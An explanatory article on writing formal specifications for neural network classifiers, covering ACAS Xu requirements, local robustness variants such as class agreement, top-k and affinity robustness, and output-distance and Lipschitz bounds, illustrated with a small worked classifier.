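# How to specify what a neural network classifier must do: class agreement, output-distance bounds and related properties

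## What it means to specify a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It may sort photographs by the animal they show, or loan applications into those to grant and those to refuse. A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, passes them through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and produces one score per class. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit a collection of labelled examples. A computer can evaluate the resulting function quickly, but a person can seldom understand it by reading the weights.

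A specification of a classifier, or property, is a precise statement of what the classifier must or must not output for a given set of inputs. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while testing covers only those that somebody tried, and some programs can sometimes prove that a given network meets a specification. Such a proof is only as useful as the specification, and good specifications are hard to write for classifiers because, for many of their tasks, nobody can write down a general rule for the right answer. Much of the work in this field therefore goes into weaker properties that can be written down and are still worth proving.

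### Scores, top class and confidence

A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the largest logit is the top class, or argmax, and is normally the classifier's answer. Two classes can tie for the largest logit, so a careful definition needs a rule for ties. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines argmax as the set of all classes that share the largest logit and then takes the lowest-numbered one. The margin is the top class's logit minus the next highest logit.

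Many classifiers go on to convert the logits into numbers that behave like probabilities. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which turns logits z₁, …, zₙ into

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

The number pᵢ is the classifier's confidence in class i. Confidences are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits, so the class with the largest logit also has the highest confidence. The formula does not guarantee that predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, which has to be checked empirically.

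Take a classifier with two inputs, a and b, and three classes, whose logits are

(3a + b, a + 2b, b).

At the input (1, 1), the logits are 4, 3 and 1, so class 1 is the top class and the margin is 1. The exponentials of the logits are about 54.60, 20.09 and 2.72, which sum to about 77.40. Dividing each by the sum gives confidences of about 70.54%, 25.95% and 3.51%. Because this classifier has no hidden layers, it is easy to see where its top class changes. At an input (a, b), the first logit exceeds the second by 2a − b and the third by 3a, so class 1 is the sole top class exactly when a is positive and b is less than 2a.

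### Preconditions, postconditions and counterexamples

A specification consists of a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the network's output must satisfy for each of those inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the pair as (Φ, Ψ). A network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) is true for every input x for which Φ(x) is true. The specification doesn't constrain the network's output for any other input, so if no input satisfies the precondition, every network meets the specification.

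One specification for the small classifier is that if a > 0, then class 3 is not the top class. This holds for all of the infinitely many inputs with a > 0, because the first logit exceeds the third by 3a. Another specification, that if b > a, then class 2 is the top class, fails. At (1, 1.5) the precondition is true, but the logits are 4.5, 4 and 1.5, so class 1 is the top class. An input like this, which meets the precondition and violates the postcondition, is a counterexample, and a single counterexample shows that the specification fails.

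A verifier is a program that does this work for networks too large to check by hand. In the definition of *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), it returns either true, or false with a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) adds a third outcome that occurs in practice, in which the verifier reaches no conclusion. The most common non-linear function in these networks, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so each ReLU unit is in one of two states. A network with n of them can split into as many as 2ⁿ linear cases, and a verifier that cannot rule out most of those cases early will run out of time.

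Many preconditions require an input to be close to one given input, called the reference input. A norm measures how close they are by giving the size of the change from one to the other. The maximum norm takes the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm takes the ordinary straight-line distance. All inputs within distance ε of the reference input form a perturbation ball of radius ε. Around (1, 1) with ε = 0.1, the maximum norm gives a square on which a and b each run from 0.9 to 1.1, while the Euclidean norm gives a disc. These balls contain different inputs, so a specification that uses a perturbation ball is incomplete unless it names the norm. For example, the corner (1.1, 1.1) is in the square but outside the disc, because its straight-line distance from the centre is about 0.14.

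### When the inputs mean something: ACAS Xu

Some classifiers have inputs that engineers already know how to reason about. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on verifying networks with ReLU units, uses the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which mapped sensor measurements to manoeuvres, with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

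Each network takes five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the two speeds, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, the reverse of the usual convention, so "minimal" here corresponds to "top" elsewhere.

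Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements, φ₁ to φ₁₀. Two of them, in full:

- **φ₁.** Precondition: ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60. Postcondition: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.
- **φ₃.** Precondition: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960. Postcondition: the score for "clear of conflict" is not the minimal score.

φ₃ applies when the intruder is straight ahead and flying almost directly at the aircraft, so the system clearly should not report "clear of conflict". The requirement is narrow because the two aircraft would close the gap in under a second at those speeds, and because it rules out only that one advisory without specifying which other is right. φ₁ applies to a slow intruder more than ten miles away. It caps the score for "clear of conflict" but does not require the network to choose that advisory, since another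 might score lower.

The wording of such a property needs care. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a verification platform, first states the postcondition of φ₃ as "clear of conflict" scoring at least as high as some other advisory. The file at the end of the tutorial instead requires it to score strictly higher than at least one other advisory. The two versions differ when "clear of conflict" ties for the lowest score, which only the first allows.

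Katz and colleagues proved φ₃ for all 42 networks on which they tested it, and φ₁ for 41 of 45; the verifier timed out on the other four. Their φ₂ has the same precondition as φ₁ and requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the networks were eventually judged to be behaving acceptably, because they have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far off. φ₈ requires that, when vertical separation is large, "weak left" be followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The counterexample to φ₈ confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the plan was to retrain the network. A counterexample shows only that the network does not satisfy the requirement, so someone who knows what the system is for still has to decide which of the two to change.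 ACAS Xu had such people, and a lookup table for them to consult.

### Why nobody can specify a "7"

No such table exists for photographs. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. The desired requirement is that if the image shows a 7, the top class is "7". The postcondition is easy to write, but the precondition would have to be a formula over 784 numbers that is true of every 7, whatever its slant, thickness or position, with or without a crossbar, and of nothing else. Listing all the images that show a 7 would not help either, because 256 brightness levels per pixel allow about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images.

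*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) argues that image classifiers have no formal specification in the usual sense. Let f be the function that assigns to each image the label a human would give it. Training produces a network f̂ that approximates f from a finite number of examples, and the network would be fully correct if f̂ equalled f. But f depends on human perception, so we can't write it out, although we can ask a person for its value at a particular image. Bollig adds what I take to be the central point, that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a neural network any more.

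of the matter: people train networks for exactly those tasks that they can perform and cannot define. ACAS Xu was an exception, because there the definition came first and the network only compressed it.

The older, statistical way around the problem is to estimate the classifier's risk, or expected error, which is the probability that f̂(x) differs from f(x) when x is drawn from some distribution μ of images. One collects images, has people label them and counts the classifier's mistakes. This needs no formula for f, but the result is an average that depends heavily on μ. Suppose that class 1 is the true class of every input to the small classifier with a and b between 0 and 1. The classifier errs where b exceeds 2a, which is a quarter of that square, so its risk is 25% if inputs are spread evenly over the square. If a and b always fall between 0.9 and 1.1 instead, and the true class is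 still 1, the risk is zero. A low risk also doesn't guarantee that any particular decision is correct, especially when someone chooses inputs to cause mistakes. Huang and colleagues wanted a guarantee about individual decisions, so they asked whether the network's answer stays constant across a region around a given image.

Another option is to specify the system that contains the classifier. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues discuss an automatic braking system in which a network detects obstacles in camera images. Nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixels, but it is easy to state the requirement that the vehicle, whenever it is moving, must be more than some distance Δ from every object around it. It is harder to turn that requirement into a specification of the network. Testers can use the constraints that Seshia and colleagues derived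 from such system-level requirements to decide where to look for failures, but those constraints do not fully specify the network itself.

### The kinds of property people do write

A classifier can still be specified in part. Seshia and colleagues surveyed the properties that researchers had stated, explicitly or implicitly, in work on designing, attacking and verifying neural networks. Five of their categories apply directly to classifiers.

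| Type of property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A small change to the input does not produce a wrong output | A stop sign remains "stop sign" when every pixel shifts slightly |
| Input-output relation | Every input that meets one condition gets an output that meets another | An intruder straight ahead and approaching never yields "clear of conflict" |
| Monotonicity | Moving the input up in some order never moves the output down | A higher income, all else equal, never turns a granted loan into a refusal |
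| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the decision | Two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision |
| Semantic invariance | Inputs with the same relevant meaning get the same output | A car detector gives the same answer when the car appears elsewhere in the picture |

The categories overlap, as the survey acknowledges, and they differ in logical form. Monotonicity compares two inputs, so its counterexamples are pairs of inputs. Some versions of fairness concern a whole population. Demographic parity, for example, requires that the probability of a given decision not depend on the sensitive attribute, so no single input can violate it.

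For monotonicity, it also matters which output the property constrains. In the small classifier, the first logit rises with both a and b. Yet moving from (1, 1) to (1, 3) changes the logits from (4, 3, 1) to (6, 7, 3), and the predicted class changes from 1 to 2 because the second logit rises more than the first. Similarly, a proof that the score for "grant the loan" never falls as income rises would not rule out an applicant losing the loan because their income is higher.

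### Local robustness as the usual substitute

Specifying most of these properties requires knowledge of the task, such as that income should count in an applicant's favour, or which attributes the law protects. Specifying local robustness, which requires the classification to stay stable near one reference input, takes only a labelled example and a distance.

*Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, works through the construction for MNIST. It starts from an image labelled "7" and allows every pixel to change by at most ε, as long as its value stays between 0 and 1. It requires "7" to outscore the other nine digits on every resulting image, then does the same for each labelled image in the collection. This replaces a precondition nobody could write, that the image shows a 7, with simple inequalities on 784 numbers that limit how far the image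 can be from this particular 7.

The property doesn't cover sevens that lie outside the balls, and it assumes that a human would give the same label to everything inside them. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the user who picks the region has to vouch for it. If the property only compares the network's answers with each other, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input counts as perfectly robust.

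Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, judge that the field is still centred on local robustness, although researchers have proposed fairness constraints and other higher-level specifications. Their reason is that a functional specification for images and text is often impractical or impossible, while local robustness remains well defined. They regard this as a limitation and call for more expressive specification languages. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes most robustness verifiers as working on one ball at a time, and objects that network designers typically care about all the relevant balls.

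*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,618 problem instances from the annual competition for verifiers, each consisting of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. For image classifiers, the usual question is whether a small perturbation can change the class. One set of 200 instances allows each pixel of a small colour photograph to change by 1/255 of its range; another applies five perturbation radii to pictures of German traffic signs. The ten ACAS Xu requirements still account for 186 instances. Other functional requirements appear mostly where the inputs are measurements. For networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component, for instance, the competition includes monotonicity properties and "if-then" properties that confine the estimate to an expected range.

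Even for a single labelled image, "the classification stays stable" is too vague to be a specification. It may mean that the top class stays the same, that the scores change by no more than a fixed amount, or that the score of the correct class stays above a threshold. A network can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another.

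## Requiring the same top class

One definition of local robustness requires every input in the perturbation ball to have the same top class. This property is called class agreement here and classification robustness in some papers. The scores may change as long as the same class keeps the largest one.

### One inequality per rival class

Let x₀ be the reference input, c the class that the network must output, and N_j(x) the logit of class j at input x. Class agreement with radius ε requires that

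for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every class j ≠ c.

A classifier with n classes must satisfy n − 1 inequalities, one for each rival class, at every input in the ball. A verifier can check each rival separately, because violating any one inequality refutes the property. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz et al., 2017) searches for an input at which a given rival scores at least as high as the expected class. It starts with the rival that comes second at the centre of the region, since that rival is the most likely to produce a counterexample. If the verifier proves for every rival that no such input exists, the whole region has the expected top class. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) still treats an input as non-robust if any rival class can overtake the expected one.

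In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) combine the inequalities into a single number, the score of class c minus the highest rival score. The property holds exactly when this number is positive throughout the region.

The small classifier with logits (3a + b, a + 2b, b) ranks class 1 highest at the reference input (1, 1). In the maximum norm, the inputs within ε of (1, 1) form a square. The gap between the first two logits, 2a − b, is smallest at the corner where a = 1 − ε and b = 1 + ε, where it equals 2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 1 − 3ε. The gap between the first and third logits, 3a, is at least 3 − 3ε. Both gaps are therefore positive throughout the square, and class agreement holds, exactly when ε is below 1/3. In the Euclidean norm the limit rises to 1/√5, or about 0.447, which is the distance from (1, 1) to the line 2a − b = 0. The line where classes 1 and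 3 tie is further away.

This classifier has no hidden layers, so the smallest gap shrinks at a constant rate as the ball grows. But Anderson and colleagues give a network with one input, two ReLU units and two classes in which the second class leads by exactly 1 at every input from −1 to 1. Beyond 1, the lead falls by 3 per unit of input and reaches zero at 4/3. At 2, the first class wins by 8 to 6. The margin at the reference input is therefore a poor guide to how far class agreement extends, and finding out requires examining the region itself.

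### Which class the inputs must agree on

The definition does not specify how c is chosen. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, use the true label of the reference input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, use the class the network predicts for the reference input. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, also defines a version in which c can be any class, provided that the same class is the top class everywhere in the ball.

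Under strict inequalities, requiring every input in the ball to have the same top class is logically equivalent to requiring every input to have the class the network predicts at the reference input. The reference input lies in the ball, so the shared class must be the one predicted there. Wurm separates the two properties because, with some activation functions, an exact algorithm may be unable to determine which output is largest even at one input, and so can't determine the class c in advance. For a ReLU network, running the network on the reference input gives c. The single-class version is still useful when the precondition describes a region that has no reference input.

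The choice between the true label and the network's prediction matters when the network is wrong. The small classifier predicts class 2 at (1, 3). Suppose the true label is 1. Agreement with the true label then fails for every radius, including zero, because the reference input is itself a counterexample. The network still agrees with its own prediction for every ε below 1/3, because the second logit leads the first by at least 1 − 3ε in the ball and leads the third by more.

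Casadio and colleagues prefer to compare the network with its own output rather than with the true label. They are concerned with training, where one term of the objective rewards accuracy and another rewards robustness. If the robustness term uses the true label, it penalises a network for being wrong even where the network is perfectly stable, so the two terms no longer measure different things. This is a good reason in training but a weak one in a safety claim, because a car that consistently reads a stop sign as a speed limit is still unsafe.

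A classifier that always predicts the same class satisfies class agreement around every input, at every radius, if c is the classifier's own prediction or can be any single class. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses such a classifier as a trivial example of a model that is robust but not good. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that the accuracy of such a classifier can be as low as one divided by the number of classes, and therefore does not use the definition of robustness that ignores true labels.

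Izza and Marques-Silva assume the classifier is not constant, which rules out only the most extreme case. If we add 1,000 to the first logit of the small classifier, it still outputs class 2 when b is large enough, so it is not constant. But it outputs class 1 for every input with a and b between 0 and 1. If all the data come from that square, the modified classifier is as useless as a constant one and passes the same tests.

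Checking agreement with the true label detects both. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a constant classifier matches the true label on only a tenth of the images. Verified-robust accuracy, the usual summary figure, gives the same protection because it is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which class agreement is proved.

### Ties

At ε = 1/3, the square around (1, 1) has a corner at (2/3, 4/3), where the small classifier's logits are 10/3, 10/3 and 4/3, so classes 1 and 2 tie. The definition above uses strict inequalities, so the property fails. It would hold if the definition required only N_c(x) ≥ N_j(x), because no class outscores class 1 in the square.

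Papers differ on whether they allow ties. Anderson and colleagues count a tie as a counterexample, as does the search in *DeepSafe*. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) requires only that the desired class's score equal the maximum, which permits ties. If the definition uses argmax, whether a tie is a counterexample depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the lowest-numbered class wins, as in Bollig's lecture notes, the classifier still outputs 1 at (2/3, 4/3), but swapping the numbers of the two classes would make the same input a counterexample.

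A safety claim should use the strict form. Under the non-strict form, a network that gives every class a score of zero at every input satisfies class agreement for every image and every label. More generally, when the top scores tie, the predicted class depends on whatever tie-breaking rule the deployed software uses.

Rounding is another reason to avoid ties. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the radius that a certification method guarantees in exact arithmetic from the radius that an implementation computes, which may not be sound. A specification can leave some room for rounding error by requiring N_c(x) ≥ N_j(x) + m for a fixed m > 0. With m = 0.1, the small classifier meets this requirement around (1, 1) for ε up to 0.3.

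### When the ball crosses a real boundary

The true class may change within the ball. Suppose the small classifier is correct at every input, so the true class changes from 1 to 2 where b exceeds 2a. The ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 1) contains (0.6, 1.4), whose true class is 2. Any correct classifier must answer 1 at (1, 1) and 2 at (0.6, 1.4), so it violates class agreement.

Casadio and colleagues raise the same problem for images. Some data sets contain "uncertain" images, for which a small perturbation should ideally change the class, and training a network to give the same answer throughout the ball around many of them could reduce its accuracy considerably. A smaller ball may avoid a boundary that is some distance away, but it helps much less when the classes themselves overlap. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) point to images that contain two kinds of subject,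 where the choice of label is arbitrary, and to understandable mistakes such as taking a leopard for a jaguar. For such cases they propose keeping the ball and weakening the postcondition.

### Forbidding some classes and permitting others

Often only certain mistakes are dangerous. Gopinath and colleagues want a guarantee that a network that reads traffic lights never classifies a green light as red or a red light as green, though classifying green as yellow may be tolerable. A forbidden-class property states that class f is not the top class for any input in the ball. The ACAS Xu requirement φ₃, that "clear of conflict" must not be the chosen advisory, has this form.

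For ε below 1, the small classifier never predicts class 3 around (1, 1), because the first logit always exceeds the third. At ε = 0.5, class agreement already fails, but the forbidden-class property still holds.

Class agreement requires c to outscore every other class, whereas forbidding f requires only that at least one other class outscore f. *DeepSafe* checks that the expected class outscores f, which is stronger than forbidding f, so a failed check doesn't show that f can win, as Gopinath and colleagues warn. For example, suppose f is class 3 and the region is a maximum-norm ball of radius 1.2 around (1, 1.5), where class 1 is on top. The logits at (−0.2, 1.5) are 0.9, 2.8 and 1.5, so class 3 outscores class 1 and the check fails. But class 3 is never on top in this ball, because the second logit exceeds the third by a + b, which is at least 0.1.

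Gopinath and colleagues tried the check on 40 regions of one ACAS Xu network, each built around a dense cluster of inputs with the same label. They ruled out all rival advisories in 18 regions. In 9 more, they ruled out some rivals before the twelve-hour limit expired, where checking class agreement alone would have given no result. The digit network did worse. In eight of ten regions, every rival digit scored at least as high as the expected one for some input, and in the other two, they found counterexamples for every rival except the lowest-scoring one. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) later used such partial guarantees in specifications of larger systems, to state what the network contributes when its input falls in a known region.

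A specification can also permit a group of classes G by requiring the top class to belong to G throughout the ball, which is the same as forbidding every class outside G. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies a related idea to networks that label each part of an image. When the prediction under random noise fluctuates between "rider" and "person", the method can certify the coarser label "human" instead of abstaining. The coarser label carries less information, so the paper argues that ordinary certified accuracy is not a fair way to compare the two approaches.

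### Top-k agreement and its relaxations

Researchers often measure the top-k accuracy of image classifiers with many similar classes, counting a prediction as correct if the true label is among the k highest-scoring classes. Leino and Fredrikson looked for a corresponding robustness property. They write Fᵏ(x) for the set of classes whose logits at x are at least as large as the k-th highest. Top-k agreement requires Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x₀) for every x in the ball, so the classes in the set may change order as long as the set stays the same.

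At (1, 1), the small classifier's top-2 set contains classes 1 and 2, and it stays the same as long as both outscore class 3. The first logit exceeds the third by at least 3 − 3ε, and the second exceeds the third by at least 2 − 2ε. Both bounds are positive for ε below 1, so the top-2 set is unchanged up to that limit, which is three times the limit for class agreement.

Top-2 agreement can also be harder to satisfy than top-1 agreement. At (1, −0.9) the logits are 2.1, −0.8 and −0.9. With ε = 0.1, class 1 stays on top by at least 2.6, but classes 2 and 3 swap ranks at (0.9, −1), so the top-2 set changes from {1, 2} to {1, 3}. Top-k accuracy never falls as k increases, and Leino and Fredrikson wanted a property that likewise never gets harder to satisfy.

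Relaxed top-K robustness holds if, for some k from 1 to K, the set of the k highest-scoring classes is the same throughout the ball. Class agreement is the case K = 1, and raising K can only make the property easier to satisfy. K must be smaller than the number of classes, because the set of all classes never changes and every network would satisfy the property.

A specification should fix k before it quantifies over the inputs. The formula printed in the paper places "there is some k" after "for every x", which allows a different k for each input, while the explanation and the proof use one k for the whole ball. The small classifier shows the difference at (1, 0) with ε = 0.8 and K = 2. At (0.2, 0.8) the top class changes from 1 to 2, but the top-2 set is still {1, 2}. At (0.2, −0.8) the top class is still 1, but the top-2 set is {1, 3}. The printed formula holds because every input in the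 ball keeps either the original top class or the original top-2 set, even though neither stays the same across the whole ball.

Relaxed top-K robustness lets any classes share a set, even a stop sign and a speed limit sign. Affinity robustness restricts which classes may do so. The user supplies affinity sets, each a group of classes among which confusion is acceptable. The property holds if, for some k, the top-k set is the same throughout the ball and lies inside one affinity set. With affinity sets {1, 2} and {3}, the small classifier satisfies it around (1, 1) for ε below 1. With {1, 3} and {2}, only the top-1 set lies inside an affinity set, so the bound on ε drops back to 1/3.

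Affinity robustness is stricter than requiring the top class to stay in a permitted group. In the ball around (1, 0), the top class is always 1 or 2, so the classifier meets the permitted-group requirement for {1, 2}. It fails affinity robustness with {1, 2} and {3} because class 3 enters the top two. If only the top class matters, the permitted group is the more direct specification.

A different top-k property requires only that one particular class stay among the k highest-scoring classes. Leino and Fredrikson attribute it to Jia and colleagues, who used the true label as that class, and object that nobody knows the true label of a new input after deployment. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes certifiers for this property against attacks that alter one patch of an image. For each possible patch position, they count the other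 classes that could reach the given label's score. If the count is below k for every position, the label stays in the top k.

### How much the relaxed properties gain

Leino and Fredrikson trained networks with an extra output that means "reject". This output scores highest whenever a bound on how quickly the gaps between scores can change is too weak to prove the chosen property. A rejected input may still satisfy the property, since the bound can be loose. They compared class agreement with the relaxed properties on EuroSAT (satellite images of ten kinds of land use), CIFAR-100 (100 classes grouped into 20 superclasses) and Tiny-ImageNet, using a perturbation radius of 0.141 in the Euclidean norm.

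| Data | Property | Certified, with the true label in the certified set | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Class agreement | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | Affinity: highway, river, crops | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class agreement | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |
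| CIFAR-100 | Affinity: superclasses | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Class agreement | 21.0% | 63.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% |

Part of the gain comes from the scoring. Under a relaxed property, an image counts as a success if its true label is anywhere in the largest set that the network can certify. On EuroSAT, accuracy without any perturbation also rises, from 86.2% to 98.7%, because any of the top three classes counts as correct. There is some sign of real improvement, since on CIFAR-100 the relaxed network certified the top class alone for 5% of the images that the ordinary network had rejected. That figure leaves out any images that lost such a guarantee, so it doesn't show the net effect. According to Leino and Fredrikson, about 80% of certified images received a guarantee for the top class alone.

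The classes that the relaxed network groups together are better evidence that the relaxation suits the data. The ordinary EuroSAT network rejected 39% of the highway images. The relaxed network certified 72% of those rejected images, often grouping "highway" with "annual crop" or "residential buildings", which may well appear in a picture of a road. On CIFAR-100, 78% of the certified sets fell within a single superclass, although the relaxed training did not use superclasses. The other 22% spanned more than one superclass, and a user who cares which classes are confused would need affinity robustness to exclude them.

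Leino and Fredrikson also applied affinity robustness to ACAS Xu, with each pair of neighbouring advisories as an affinity set, so that "weak left" may become "strong left" but not "strong right". Their network rejected 19.5% of inputs at a radius of 0.01 and certified each of the others in a single evaluation. *DeepSafe* took 7.6 hours on average for the inputs it certified. The comparison favours the newer method, because Leino and Fredrikson trained a new network on synthetic data to be easy to certify, while *DeepSafe* had to work with an existing network.

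### Changes in confidence

All of these properties compare scores with one another, and none limits how much the scores may change. Around (1, 1) with ε = 0.3, the small classifier satisfies class agreement, but its confidence in class 1 is 70.5% at the centre, 85.5% at (1.3, 0.7) and 49.3% at (0.7, 1.3), where class 2 has 44.6%. A system that acts only on predictions with at least 60% confidence would act at the centre but not at (0.7, 1.3), even though the top class is the same. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by 10 would raise its confidence at (1, 1) to more than 99.99% without changing the top class of any input, so class agreement would hold for exactly the same balls.

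## Bounding how far the outputs may move

An output-distance bound limits how much the scores themselves may change. For a reference input x₀, a radius ε and a tolerance δ, it requires that

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

Casadio and colleagues call this property standard robustness. The postcondition doesn't mention classes, so the property also suits networks that estimate a quantity, such as a temperature. The property only limits how far outputs may be from the network's own output at x₀, so a network that is wrong at x₀ can still satisfy it.

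The formula contains two distances, so a complete specification has to name a norm for each. Suppose the inputs of the small classifier change from (1, 1) to (1 + s, 1 + t), where s and t are each at most ε in size. Its logits (3a + b, a + 2b, b) then change by (3s + t, s + 2t, t). These changes are largest when s and t both equal ε or both equal −ε, and their sizes are then 4ε, 3ε and ε. The outputs have then moved by 4ε in the maximum norm, √26·ε (about 5.1ε) in the Euclidean norm, and 8ε in the sum norm, which adds up the sizes of the separate changes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the classifier meets the bound in the maximum norm (0.4) but not in the Euclidean norm (0.51) or the sum norm (0.8).

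### The Lipschitz condition

A distance bound allows the same movement everywhere in the ball, however close the input is to x₀. The local Lipschitz condition with constant L makes the allowance proportional to the distance:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖.

This condition implies a distance bound with δ = Lε, because for any x in the ball, the outputs move by at most L‖x − x₀‖, and ‖x − x₀‖ is at most ε.

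The small classifier satisfies the condition with L = 4 if both norms are the maximum norm. For a linear map, this constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any one row, here 3 + 1. In a ball of radius 0.1, the condition implies the distance bound δ = 0.4, but it is much stricter than that bound near the centre. For an input 0.001 away from x₀, the condition allows the output to move by at most 0.004, while the distance bound still allows 0.4.

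Like δ, the constant L depends on the norms. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it for any pair of norms, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. With the Euclidean norm for both, the small classifier's constant is about 3.66.

The local condition compares each input only with x₀, so it doesn't limit how steeply the output changes between two other inputs in the ball. Wurm gives the example of a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. It satisfies the local condition around 0 with L = 1, yet it is discontinuous everywhere else. A ReLU network is continuous, but it can still be steep away from the centre. The network ReLU(40x − 2) − ReLU(40x − 2.04) outputs 0 up to x = 0.05, rises to 0.04 at x = 0.051 and then stays constant. It satisfies the condition around 0 with L = 1, although its slope between those two points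 is 40. Limiting that slope requires a property of pairs of inputs, like the global versions of these bounds.

### Whether some L always exists

Casadio and colleagues correctly state that the Lipschitz condition is stronger than the distance bound. They add that some models meet a distance bound but fail the Lipschitz condition for every L, because one can make the distance ‖x − x₀‖ small enough to violate the inequality. This is true of some functions, such as the square root of |x|, which moves by at most 1 within distance 1 of zero. At x = 0.0001 it has moved by 0.01, a hundred times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero.

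The claim is false for ReLU networks, including the ones Casadio and colleagues trained. A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each, so there is a steepest slope. Along a straight line from x₀ to x, the output can change by at most that slope times the length of the line, so the slope serves as L. Moving x closer to x₀ doesn't produce a violation, because the change in the output shrinks too.

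Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Attention layers, which let transformer models weigh parts of their input against each other, are the exception because their slope grows without limit as their inputs grow. Within a ball of fixed radius the slope is still bounded, so these layers do have a local L.

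A network can still fail the Lipschitz condition for an L fixed in advance. The network ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is constant on either side. Around 0 with ε = 0.1, it meets the distance bound δ = 1. It fails the Lipschitz condition with L = 10, because at x = 0.001 the output has moved by 1 and the condition allows only 0.01. It satisfies the condition with L = 1000. For any L chosen beforehand, replacing 1000 with a large enough number gives a network that fails the condition, but no single network fails it for every L.

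### Logits or probabilities

The outputs in these formulas can be the logits or the confidences that softmax computes from them, and the choice changes the property. At (1, 1) the small classifier's logits are (4, 3, 1). Adding 10 to each gives (14, 13, 11), which is 10 away in the maximum norm but produces the same confidences, because every exponential in softmax is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in the division. This change would violate a logit bound with δ = 5, even though it affects neither the class nor the confidences.

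In the other direction, a small movement of the logits guarantees a small movement of the confidences. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in the Euclidean norm, correcting earlier work that gave it as 1. The same constant holds in the maximum norm, because the absolute slopes of the confidence pᵢ with respect to the logits add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which never exceeds 1/2. A logit bound of δ therefore implies a confidence bound of δ/2. With ε = 0.1, the small classifier's logits move by at most 0.4, so its confidences move by at most 20 percentage points. The confidence in class 1 in fact falls by at most 6.6 points. For a tolerance as large as δ = 10, the confidence bound is 5, which rules nothing out because no confidence can change by more than 1.

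A classifier's confidences can stay within a bound even as its output moves much closer to a class change. If the small classifier's weights are multiplied by 10, its logits at (1, 1) are (40, 30, 10). If the first logit then falls to 35, the margin halves, but the confidence in class 1 is still 99.3%.

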